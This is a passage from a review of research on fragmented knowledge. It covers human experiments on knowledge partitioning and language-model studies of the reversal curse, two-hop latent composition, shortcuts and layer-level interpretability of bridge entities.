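In a second experiment, the researchers described some fires as back-burns, which firefighters light in the path of an advancing fire to use up its fuel, and others as fires to be controlled. Experts expected a back-burn to climb the slope against the wind, but expected a physically identical fire to go downhill with the wind if it was described as one to be controlled. Novices' predictions didn't depend on the description in this way.

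The experts' habit probably came from experience. Firefighters set back-burns only in light winds, when the slope matters most, while most of the fires they have to control occur in strong winds. Lewandowsky and Kirsner conclude that expertise may consist of separate and sometimes mutually exclusive components of knowledge. Their result fits separate stores of knowledge, but also a single memory in which the word "back-burn" brings only one of the two rules to mind.

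The experts' opposite predictions might not involve fragmentation at all. They could have had a single, coherent but false belief that back-burns climb slopes and other fires follow the wind. To rule this out, we would need to know whether they thought the description of a fire made a difference to how it spreads. An expert who said it didn't, but kept making opposite predictions for identical fires, would be a much clearer case of divided belief.

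Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang (2002), in *Simplified learning in complex situations*, created a similar pattern in people with no special knowledge of fires. Participants learned how the speed of a fire on a slope depends on a downhill wind. In light winds the fire moves uphill, and more wind slows it. Once the wind is strong enough to overcome the effect of the slope, the fire moves downhill, and more wind speeds it up. The graph of speed against wind is therefore U-shaped. Most fires on the falling half of the graph had the label "back-burn", and most on the rising half had the label "to be controlled".

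The researchers then paired each label with winds from the other half of the graph. When asked about a back-burn in a strong wind, many participants extended the falling half of the graph, as if they had never learned that strong winds speed fires up. Their answers closely resembled those of a control group who had learned only the falling half.

This is better evidence for separate stores, if a store is information that people use as a unit and not a place in the brain. The label made a whole rule available, and the participants applied it to new cases. If the label had only made a few remembered fires easier to recall, we would expect what the participants had learned about strong winds to somewhat affect their answers. They might have believed that the labels mattered, so the experiment doesn't show that they contradicted themselves.

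Experiments on sorting shapes support the same conclusion. Yang and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, showed people rectangles with a vertical bar inside. Each rectangle belonged to one of two categories, depending on its height and the position of the bar, and two boundaries separated the categories. During training, the colour of the shape showed which boundary was relevant but didn't reveal the category. Roughly a third of the participants learned a separate rule for each colour, and would put the same shape in different categories when its colour changed. A slightly larger group ignored the colour and learned both boundaries. *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003) reports that, for people who used separate rules, what they knew in one context had no effect on their strategy in the other.

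Yang and Lewandowsky also compared computer models of how people might do this. A model that stores individual examples and classifies new shapes by their similarity to those examples couldn't reproduce the pattern, but a model that combines several learned rules and learns when to rely on each could. This counts against one simple account of cue-dependent retrieval and in favour of separate rules, though the rules could still be stored in one memory, with colour as the cue that selects between them.

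Researchers have also found some of the conditions in which people divide their knowledge this way. In *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, Yang and Lee had people predict the position of a target that moved in a wave. Some participants relied on a context cue if it had been systematically paired with the target's movements, but not if the pairing had been random. This fits either explanation, since the cue could select a store or help someone retrieve a rule. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang found no division when people quickly learned a simple rule in which one quantity rose steadily with another.

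*Population of Linear Experts* (2004) turned these findings into a general model, in which people learn a complicated curve by dividing it into straight lines. *Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts* (Proulx, Hélie and colleagues, 2007) tested the model with variations on the fire task. Fewer people divided their knowledge when the display included irrelevant information, and the straight-line divisions disappeared with practice. Some participants used curves instead. Proulx and colleagues kept the idea that people combine several partial rules, but concluded that the rules aren't always straight lines and that people don't always divide their knowledge. The model's predictions were definite enough to test, and some were wrong. The results concern how people divide a task, and don't show whether they keep the rules in separate stores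 or use a cue to retrieve different rules from one store.

### The general and the tumour

In the fire experiments, people used the wrong knowledge. People can also fail to use relevant knowledge they acquired a few minutes earlier. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable tumour. A doctor has rays that can destroy the tumour, but at full strength they would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and at low strength they would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

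Some participants had first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads to it would explode under a large force, so the general divided the army into small groups, which approached along different roads and arrived together. About 10 percent of people solve the tumour problem without the story, and about 30 percent solve it after reading the story but not being told it is relevant. About 75 percent solve it when given a hint to use the story.

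The hint does not mention rays or tumours, so most of the people it helped must already have had the information they needed. This supports cue-dependent retrieval more than separate stores. People read the story and the problem in the same session, so if the mind mainly organised information by place, the story should have been in the fragment already active. Someone could propose separate fragments for warfare and medicine, but would need independent evidence for them.

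But people also learn from the hint that the story is relevant, which they might not have realised even if they had it in mind. About a quarter of people fail even with the hint. If they remember the story, their difficulty is working out how it applies, which is closer to the chess player's problem than to Lucille's.

### Predicting new cases

Murez writes in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* that theories of fragments risk being either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". The function-learning experiments show that a theory can avoid both. The researchers knew each fire's label before anyone made a prediction about it, and the half of the graph that went with that label predicted people's answers for winds they had rarely or never seen with that label. The fragments proposed for the warehouse fire don't meet this standard, because we couldn't have predicted from the proposal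 that the correction would go into its own fragment.

A fragment explains something only if we can state in advance the conditions that activate it, and those conditions correctly predict new cases. We can apply this standard to any thinker without first working out how it stores information.

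## When do language models fail to combine facts they have learned?

Failures to combine facts are easier to test in language models than in people. Researchers can invent facts that are new to a model, control exactly how it learns them, and predict which questions it should fail. It is much harder to control what a person already knows and where they learned it.

### Facts that work in only one direction

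The best-known failure of this kind involves a single fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" did not learn that B is A. They invented celebrities and gave each one a description. For 30 of them, the training sentences always put the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". For another 30, the name always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, which helps a model learn the fact itself and not just one sentence. The training also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts hold in either order.

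Berglund and colleagues then tested the largest version of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. When the description had come before the name in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7 percent of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1 percent of names. When the name had come first, the model gave the right description 50 percent of the time and never gave the right name. Training on more than ten times as much data didn't help.

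When given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, whereas Lucille would surely have thought "Gretl" more likely than "Winston".

The model has imperfect recall, because only some questions bring out the information it has. Jack, likewise, can get from Beatrice's name to her apartment but not from her apartment to her name. Berglund and colleagues also describe the model's failure as one of logical deduction, though they admit that this is a simplification. On the possible-worlds theory there is nothing to deduce, because "A is B" and "B is A" are true in exactly the same worlds. Models can also make the inference itself, since they can answer questions that start from B if the prompt states that A is B.

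The researchers looked for the same pattern in real facts by asking GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79 percent of the time, correctly answering, for example, that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But when they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This evidence is weaker because the researchers couldn't check how often GPT-4's training data stated the facts in each order, and because OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal details about private individuals. Older Llama models without such training had a similar gap, though, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

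The reversal curse also occurs in newer models than those in which Berglund and colleagues found it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested for it with four sets of invented facts. In one set of 20,000 facts, all but 200 appeared in both directions during training, and those 200 appeared in only one. After ordinary next-word training, the model's accuracy on the missing direction of the 200 facts was still close to zero.

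Accuracy rose when the training also hid some words and made the model fill them in. On the invented celebrities, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights reached 45 percent in the untrained direction. Accuracy fell back to zero if the training never hid the name that the model would later have to supply. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that the successful models had stored the two directions as separate entries, which would mean that the training gave them a second entry for each fact instead of the ability to reverse the first.

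*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes reversal failures to the order of words in training, and rules out the explanation that models can't connect a relation like "parent of" to its inverse. It finds that training on both orders largely removes the failure. Large models have presumably been trained on most famous facts in both orders, so their users may seldom notice the failure.

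### Two invented facts

The reversal curse doesn't explain why models couldn't say where Russ's spouse was born, because that question uses both facts in the direction the models learned them, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing.

EpiK-Eval, a 2023 benchmark, was an early test of whether models can combine information from different training documents. It divided short stories among several documents, and models did poorly on questions that needed more than one part of a story. Balesni and colleagues studied a narrower ability, latent composition, which means answering a two-hop question without writing out the intermediate step.

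There were 693 couples like Russ and Hay. For 450 of them, the training included four kinds of question and answer:

- whom the first person married
- where the spouse was born
- where the first person's spouse was born, with a step-by-step answer
- the same combined question, with an immediate answer

For the other 243, the training included only the separate questions about the marriage and the birthplace. Every item appeared in 30 wordings, so the models trained on 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 questions and answers. The 450 couples served as examples of the task, and the other 243 tested whether the models had learned a general way of doing it.

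All four models, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance on the 243 couples, even though twenty worked examples came before each test question. The two models with public weights had further help, since they could choose only from the cities that were answers in the test. Throughout training, these two models gave the correct city about as much probability as a city taken from another couple's answer.

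The models had learned more than fixed replies, since they could use the individual facts in step-by-step answers to questions they had never seen. The tests of single facts could not rule out word-for-word memorisation, because the researchers reused the questions from training.

The 450 demonstrations made no difference to the immediate answers. Llama 3 8B did just as badly when its training left out all the combined questions. A model can therefore learn two facts, train on hundreds of examples of how to join such facts, and still fail to combine the two in an immediate answer. The result doesn't rule out teaching latent composition of invented facts through fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues point out that each spouse in the demonstrations appeared in two separate facts but only one combined fact, so the training may have done too little to favour learning a general method over memorising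 the combined answers.

### Facts that appear together

The same models did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document. In one version of the experiment, every document that stated who Russ married also stated where Hay was born. Llama 3 8B could then answer some of the combined questions immediately, although no document put the two facts in one sentence.

Balesni and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for this than latent composition. If "Russ" and "Showing" are always in the same document, a model that predicts the next word can learn to link them directly, without going through Hay, and so give the right answer without combining the facts.

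Accuracy also depended on what came between the two facts. Details about the couple, such as their heights and their fondness for climbing, made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance. Even then, the model still gave the correct city slightly more probability than a random one, so the document had some effect.

In another version, the researchers did no fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, along with facts about ten other couples in random order. Llama 3 8B again answered some of the questions correctly. A direct link from training can't explain this, because the people were invented and the model had never trained on them, so it had to find both facts in the prompt.

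Newer models can do this very reliably when the chain of facts is short. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) took chains of real facts from the database Wikidata, replaced every name with an invented one, and mixed them with 16 other chains that used the same relations. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three large models with public weights, correctly answered every question that joined two facts and at least 94 percent of those that joined three. Accuracy fell steeply on longer chains. With six facts, Kimi answered 29 percent correctly and the other two performed at chance.

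But having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of links among 50 to 60 points, each labelled with two random letters. The same three models could almost always name a point directly linked to a given one, but could name a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. The second question is harder than it sounds, because the model must also rule out any point with a direct link to the starting point. Still, the drop is striking for models that combined two invented facts in ordinary language without a mistake.

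Smaller models can fail on ordinary language too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences, with three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Among models trained on up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), only the largest transformers, with 8 billion weights, did better, answering about 50 percent correctly. The transformer is the standard design for language models. Adding 500 tokens of irrelevant text removed most of their advantage. So models become able to join facts in a prompt as their size and training increase, and DeepSeek and Kimi are far larger and have had far more training.

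### One new fact and one old one

Balesni and colleagues also tested whether a model could combine an invented fact with a real one. For instance, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then tested whether it could immediately name the creator of Nadia's favourite language.

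The model could often combine an invented fact with a real one. The researchers made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, such as people's favourite languages and countries of birth. The model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. It immediately answered roughly 20 percent of the questions that combined them, just under a third of the 65 percent it could have answered if its only limit had been its knowledge of the real facts. Nadia was invented for the experiment, so no document could have linked her to Odersky, which makes this much better evidence for latent composition than the experiment with shared documents.

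In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) repeated the test with 1,380 questions and got slightly lower figures, 17 percent for Llama 3 8B and 11 percent for a Qwen model of similar size. Both models answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly when the questions used the real name instead of the description. Shi then changed the fine-tuning so that a description like "Nadia's favourite language" would affect the model in much the same way as the name "Scala". Accuracy rose to 49 percent for Llama and 41 percent for Qwen. The models already had most of what they needed to answer these questions, but after ordinary fine-tuning they could repeat the new fact and often failed to combine it with what they knew.

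Shi found a related failure when a new fact replaced an old one. Suppose a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan. It will answer "Japan" when asked her citizenship, but when asked for the head of state of her country, it may name the head of state of her old one. Three models recalled the new facts at least 97 percent of the time, and could also supply most of the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. They correctly answered a little over half of the questions that required both facts before the change, but only about 30 percent after it. A quarter to a half of the wrong answers repeated the new country instead of naming a person.

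The answers based on the old country look more like Lewis's Princeton case than the power cut. Egan's friend missed a conclusion but had no settled view that contradicted it. A model that answers "Japan" to one question and relies on another country for the next is using incompatible information for different questions. Shi doesn't report how often the models relied on the old country, so we can't tell how common this pattern is.

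The position of the new fact in the chain also matters. When it came last, so that the new country was the answer, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was 81 to 89 percent. These questions may not require much combining, because training taught the model to produce that word. The questions that matter most here are those where the new fact comes first and the model has to use it to reach something it already knew.

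### What the model has seen combined before

Fine-tuning might be a poor guide to how models learn facts in their main training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers could therefore ask the models questions such as when a certain person's friend was born.

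The researchers divided the people into two groups, and each person's friends and enemies came from that person's own group. Both groups had ordinary biographies, but only the first group also appeared in combined contexts, which related a person to an attribute of that person's friend or enemy. After this training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the first group, then tested them on the remaining quarter and on the second group.

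In the best condition, a small model with GPT-2's design answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about the first group correctly, and a model of similar size with a newer, Llama-style design answered 78 percent. For the second group, neither design got more than 2 percent right under any of the nine training mixtures. Forgetting doesn't explain this, since the GPT-2 model in its best condition still answered 82 percent of single-fact questions about the second group correctly. Increasing model size didn't help either. Without any combined contexts, versions with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million weights all scored 1 percent. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at chance throughout.

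Accuracy depended surprisingly heavily on whether the combined contexts named the friend. When they always did, as a person explaining the connection might, accuracy on the first group was only 2 percent. When they left the name out, as the test questions did, the GPT-2 model scored 54 percent with ordinary sentences and 71 percent with bare records of the same information. Contexts that named the friend helped only when the model also saw examples that left the name out.

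These results suggest that the models learned less than the 76 percent implies. Everyone in the first group had already appeared in combined contexts, so the models may have been recalling links from training. Karmim and colleagues think the training produced associations specific to these people rather than a general method of combining facts.

Karmim and colleagues also conclude that a model must see people in combined contexts to do latent composition, which seems too strong. Zhang and Chen ran a similar experiment with two groups of 500 invented entities. The models learned single facts about both groups, but saw combined sentences about only one. A standard transformer correctly answered at most 1.2 percent of the two-hop questions about the other group, much as Karmim and colleagues would predict. But Zhang and Chen also built models that pass the bridge entity on to a second round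 of processing, and two of these designs answered almost all such questions when the training rewarded only the final answer. So the limit depends on the kind of model and how it learns. The standard transformer also got less than a third of new questions right about the group it had seen in combined sentences, so lack of exposure can't have been its only problem.

Nadia is another exception. She had never appeared in a combined context, yet Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created her favourite language, Scala. Scala is a real language, and the model's original training probably included many sentences that referred to it indirectly or asked about it by way of something else. Hay had never played that role. Perhaps success depends on whether the *bridge entity* has appeared in combined contexts, and not on whether the person the question starts from has. This would fit Balesni and colleagues'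 results as well as those of Karmim and colleagues, who kept the people in the second group out of both roles. Balesni and colleagues leave the difference between their experiments unexplained, and Shi's results suggest that the way fine-tuning stores a fact also matters.

### Memorised answers and shortcuts

Invented facts make it easy to know what a model has read, but with real facts, a model may answer correctly without combining anything. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could combine the facts that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could also answer correctly because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur together,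 or because "United States" is a good guess whenever the answer is a country.

They built a test that excludes these shortcuts as far as possible:

1. They chose facts that are well known separately but that people would rarely combine, such as a person's year of birth and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature.
2. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections, and dropped any question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document.
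3. They asked each model the question again with the key information removed, for example by replacing a name with "the person". If the model still got the answer, they didn't count its success.
4. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the intermediate step or listed several candidates.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 8.4 percent of the two-hop questions for which it knew both separate facts, and GPT-4o answered 7.6 percent, the best results among 41 models. Scores were about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these controls. An earlier benchmark about celebrities looks especially vulnerable to shortcuts, because the starting point and the answer appeared together in a single public collection of training data for 85 percent of its questions.

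The overall figure of 8 percent combines very different results for different kinds of question. The two best models were right more than 80 percent of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6 percent of the time when it was a year. Years account for 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and countries for only 166, so the overall score mostly reflects the models' poor results on years and would have been much higher with a larger share of country questions.

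Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because facts about countries often appear together or in combination in the training data. This would fit the experiments on invented people. It also raises the worry that the controls missed some shortcut, since nobody outside the companies can search the training data of Claude or GPT-4o. But the scores for certain country questions stayed high after a further check, which used Google Search to look for pages that mention both the starting point and the answer.

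OLMo 7B, a smaller model, provides cleaner evidence because its developers published all its training data and the order in which it was used. Yang and colleagues found 110 two-hop questions for which OLMo answered both single-fact questions correctly at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered only 13 of these two-hop questions correctly at any point. In 12 of those cases, it learned to answer the separate questions before the combined one, although no training text mentioned both the starting point and the answer. So some latent composition develops without special training, but it was rare in this model.

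### How well current models do with familiar facts

Those results come from models that are now about two years old. In October 2026, Detkov and colleagues tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron on real facts from memory as well as on facts in the prompt. They tested each model only on chains of facts for which it had answered every separate question correctly. Without writing out their reasoning, the models answered between 37 and 64 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. None answered more than 12 percent correctly when the question required four or more facts.

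These figures probably make the models look somewhat better at combining facts than they are. One two-hop question is when the director of *Jaws* was born, and many documents must mention both the film and Steven Spielberg's year of birth, so a model could learn the answer without combining two facts. The researchers removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that should be connected only through a third. Unlike Yang and colleagues, however, they didn't search training documents for the starting point and the answer together. We don't know how much of the 37 to 64 percent would remain after that check.

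Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly, which is near the top of the same range, and shortcuts may be less of a problem with these questions. One asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, and few documents would mention Tesla together with that element. The question also goes through a number, much as most of Yang and colleagues' questions went through a year. The best models of 2024 failed on questions that went through a year. If the Tesla question is typical, models have become much better at latent composition, and not only at remembering answers. They still get many questions wrong even when they know both facts.

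Detkov and colleagues' models always combined two facts about invented names when both were in the prompt, but failed on a third to nearly two-thirds of the pairs they had to recall from memory. On long chains, the models did best when the prompt gave the facts with real names, which let them use both the prompt and their memory. With six facts, they scored between 36 and 71 percent this way, compared with 4 to 29 percent from the prompt alone and 2 to 6 percent from memory alone.

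### Conditions and outcomes

All of these figures are for answers given without written reasoning. They come from different models and questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the model has to work with | Correct answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One invented fact, with the question in the trained direction | 96.7% when the description came first in training | Berglund and colleagues |
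| The same fact, with the question reversed | 0.1% | Berglund and colleagues |
| Two invented facts from separate training documents | Chance | Balesni and colleagues |
| Two invented facts side by side in one training document | Above chance, perhaps through a direct link | Balesni and colleagues |
| Two facts in one training document, separated by facts about ten other couples | Chance | Balesni and colleagues |
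| An invented fact that leads to a familiar one | About 20%, or 11–17% in a later test | Balesni and colleagues; Shi |
| The same, with a changed method of fine-tuning | 41–49% | Shi |
| Invented people who appeared in combined contexts during training | Up to 76–78%, depending on the model's design | Karmim and colleagues |
| Invented people who appeared only in ordinary biographies | At most 2% | Karmim and colleagues |
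| Two familiar facts, with controls for shortcuts (best models of 2024) | About 8% overall, but over 80% when the link is a country | Yang and colleagues |
| Two familiar facts from memory (large open models of 2026) | 37–64% | Detkov and colleagues |
| Four or more familiar facts from memory (the same models) | At most 12% | Detkov and colleagues |
| Two facts in the prompt, under invented names (the same models) | 100% | Detkov and colleagues |

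## Why can a model state both facts and still not join them?

A wrong answer to the question about Russ's spouse doesn't show which step failed. The model may not have identified Hay, or it may have identified Hay but not found the birthplace. Researchers can't look inside Egan's friend to settle a question like this, but they can inspect a language model while it works. They can record the numbers it computes, overwrite some of them partway through a question, and see whether the answer changes.

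At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each word of the text, called the word's internal state. The next layer computes new states from these, and can carry information from earlier words to later ones but never backward. The model's answer depends on the last word's state at the final layer.

### Following a question through the layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how language models process prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To find out which entity a hidden state represented, they copied the state into a different prompt that led the model to describe that entity. If the model then wrote about Lennon, they counted the state as representing him.

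They looked for a representation of Lennon at "Imagine", the last word of the phrase that describes him. Across six models, the internal state at that position represented the bridge entity in 41 to 78 percent of cases, usually starting in an early layer. The answer appeared at the last word of the question, mostly in later layers. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared on average around layer 9 of 32, and the answer around layer 13 or 14. When the model knew both facts but answered incorrectly, the bridge entity appeared just as often, but later, around layer 12.

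This delay suggested the ordering hypothesis, that the model identifies Lennon too late to use the layers that can supply the name of his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this by running a question, copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, and continuing the run so that the copied state went through the layers in between again. Depending on the model and on which word's state they copied, at least one such copy produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the questions the model had got wrong.

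These percentages are generous because a question counted as rescued if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. The result is good evidence that the models contained what they needed, but weaker evidence about order, since a second pass through the early layers might also help by turning a state into a form that later layers can use.

In four-hop questions, however, *Layer-Order Inversion* found that the final answer could appear in Llama 3 8B's internal states before the first bridge entity did. It suggests that models recall many possible entities at once and then select among them. But it found no reversal in two-hop questions, so the step-by-step account is still a reasonable starting point for Russ and Hay.

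### Were the facts in the wrong layers?

Balesni and colleagues argued that order can't be the whole problem. If training put facts in layers at random, the marriage would come before the birthplace about half the time, and models should answer about half of the combined questions. They did no better than chance. This argument holds only if fine-tuning spreads facts evenly across the layers, which it may not do, so the researchers also controlled the order directly. They taught Llama 3 8B the marriages while changing only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24. They then trained all the layers on combined questions about the 450 demonstration couples and repeated the whole sequence. Accuracy on the other couples stayed at chance.

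They also tried to make the model identify Hay early enough. They added a training term that rewarded a suitable state at layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. In one version, the state had to predict the word "Hay". In another, it had to resemble the word's embedding, which is the list of numbers the model starts from when "Hay" appears in its input. Neither version helped, but the model learned to produce these states only for the couples in its combined training questions, not for the test couples. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a good representation of Hay would help.

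Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails to join the facts because the bridge entity has two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer when it learns whom Russ married, and to respond to "Hay" in a question when it learns where Hay was born. The training doesn't require it to represent Hay the same way both times. This could also explain why putting the facts in the right order didn't help. Layers 12 to 24 learned to supply the birthplace from the state produced by the written name "Hay", but the phrase "Russ's spouse" may produce a very different state.

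### Second facts that training never combined

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small 8-layer transformer from scratch, which gave them complete control over its training. They used made-up symbols for 2,000 entities, with 20 facts about each. The model trained on all 40,000 facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. The questions used only 95 percent of the facts, so the remaining 2,000 appeared only on their own.

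This gave the researchers four kinds of test question, depending on whether each of the two facts had been combined with another fact during training. The "first fact" links the starting entity to the bridge entity, as from Russ to Hay, and the "second fact" links the bridge entity to the answer.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Best looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in combination | Used in combination | 100% | 100% |
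| Only on its own | Used in combination | Over 80% | 97% |
| Used in combination | Only on its own | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Only on its own | Only on its own | Almost 0% | 84% |

The standard model could cope with a first fact that it had seen only on its own, but not with a second fact like that, however long the training continued. (Looped models, in the last column, use the same layers twice.)

To explain the successes, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model represented an entity the same way however a question described it. Suppose, using the invented couples, that Hay is both Russ's spouse and Kim's boss. The researchers did the equivalent of replacing the layer-5 state for "Russ's spouse" with the one for "Kim's boss", then checked whether the model still gave the right birthplace. Early in training, this swap usually made the answer wrong. It began to work at about the time the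 model started answering new questions whose facts had both appeared in combinations. Swapping in states from facts that had appeared only on their own took longer to work, and the model also took longer to succeed on the second row of the table. When the researchers added random noise to the state instead, accuracy dropped, so the model was using that state.

Early in training, then, the model in effect had a separate representation of Hay for each way of describing Hay, and it could do things with one that it couldn't do with another. This looks a lot like fragmentation, and more training removed it without adding any facts.

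But a shared representation of Hay wasn't enough for the model to combine the facts when the second fact had appeared only on its own in training. Zhang and colleagues trace this to what the upper layers learn. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. The upper layers learn to retrieve a fact about an entity only when that fact comes second in a combined training question.

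The researchers checked this by cutting connections in layers 6 to 8. Accuracy hardly changed when they stopped these layers from using the word for the entity in a single-fact question, but it fell to nearly zero when they stopped the layers from using the bridge entity's state in a two-hop question.

They then trained only the upper layers on the 2,000 neglected facts, using internal states as input instead of words. The model saw no new combined questions about those facts, yet became much better at the two kinds of question it had been failing. This supports a version of the ordering hypothesis, because the model had stored the second fact only in layers that came too early. It may also explain why Balesni and colleagues had no success even with facts in the right layers. Their upper layers learned the birthplaces from written names, while the repaired model's upper layers learned them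 from the states that bridge entities produce.

### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer sends its states through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues built one by making the upper half of the model share its weights with the lower half. The layers can in principle supply on the second pass any fact they can supply on the first, so it no longer matters whether a fact is stored early or late. Their best looped model answered 97 percent of the questions in which only the second fact had never been part of a combination, and 84 percent of those in which neither fact had been. The 8-layer version answered about 60 percent of the hardest kind. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, looped models scored 74 to 79 percent on the first kind of question and 62 to 66 percent on the second.

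In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a looped model a harder test. They made up two separate groups of 500 entities and trained the model on every fact about both, but on combined questions about only one. It answered 71 percent of new questions about that group and only 8 percent about the other. After the first pass, the researchers could read the correct bridge entity from the model's state with a probability of almost 1, so the low score was not caused by a failure to find it. The model could also supply each individual fact in one pass.

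The remaining problem was the form of the state. On the second pass, the layers received something that identified the right entity but didn't look much like the input they had learned to use. On a scale where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction, the state's similarity to the entity's embedding was only 0.27. So the researchers mixed some of the embedding into the state between the two passes:

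h′ = (1 − α)h + αe

Here h is the state after the first pass, e is the embedding of the entity that the state identifies, scaled to a standard size, and α is the share of e in the mixture. Accuracy on the second group rose from 8 to 26 percent with α = 0.1, and was close to 100 percent with α at about 0.5. The model needed no further training, and Fu and colleagues later designed a model that does this mixing itself.

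Fu and colleagues' plain looped model probably did worse than the one Zhang and colleagues built because its task was harder. The earlier experiment kept only 5 percent of the facts out of combinations, so most entities still served as bridges in some training question, whereas none of the entities in the second group of 500 did. Fu and colleagues point out a similar difference between their test and the one in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), which studies how looping helps with longer questions. Its models learned longer chains when trained with more passes, up to 16 facts with seven passes, but an eighth pass added nothing.

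A small model can also be repaired without looping. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (October 2026), Venuto and Venuto closed the same gap in a standard 8-layer transformer by changing only how the training presented single facts. They showed each fact in the usual way and then again behind a placeholder symbol, which moved it to the position where the model would normally look up the second fact in a two-hop question. The model eventually answered all the questions about facts that had never appeared in a combination, so its failure wasn't an unavoidable result of having separate layers.

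Venuto and Venuto also tested which parts of their method were necessary. When they used the placeholder only for facts that had never appeared in combinations, the model still failed to combine those facts. So besides practising a fact in the right position, the model had to see the facts from its combined questions in the same format. Without any combined questions, it failed altogether. The researchers hypothesize that the shared format lets the model extend a method it has learned for some facts to the rest. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether the new format changed where the model stored the facts or how it represented the entities.

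*Feature Resemblance* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the idea that representation matters. It proves that a highly simplified transformer can learn single facts perfectly and still be unable to join any of them, unless its training includes examples that link each bridge entity to itself. These examples make the model's representation of the entity as an answer more similar to its representation of the same entity as a starting point. But the theorem doesn't carry over directly to more realistic models. Zhang and colleagues got a model to join facts without these examples by training it on combined questions, and Venuto and Venuto found that the examples didn't work without combined questions on a more complex task.

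### A new fact that the model can only repeat

Unlike these small models, which start from nothing, large models already know a great deal when someone teaches them a new fact. Shi examined what happens inside them when the new fact has to lead to an old one.

Shi taught a model the false claim that gelato was created in Portugal, then asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. The model answered "Rome". This was one of 213 questions, and the three fine-tuned models answered only about 30 percent of them correctly, though they recalled the new facts almost perfectly.

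Shi compared the state at the end of the description in the question, "the country where gelato originated", with the original model's state in the same layer at the end of the sentence "This is about Portugal". If fine-tuning had made the description work like the name, the two states should have been close. Shi measured the squared distance between them, divided by the squared size of the second state, so that 0 means they are identical. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, the median distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after it, so fine-tuning had not brought the description closer to the new entity. In 62 percent of the questions, the state was still nearer to the old entity, which in this example is Italy.

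Shi then replaced only this state with the state for the new entity. Qwen2.5's accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from between 21 and 28 percent, depending on the method of fine-tuning, to 54 or 55 percent. The other two models reached between 35 and 51 percent. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one never gave more than 20 percent, so the improvement came from having the right entity and not from the disturbance itself. But the replacement has to happen early enough. In a separate test on models without any new facts, inserting the correct state into late layers didn't help, which agrees with Biran and colleagues' finding about bridge entities that appear too late.

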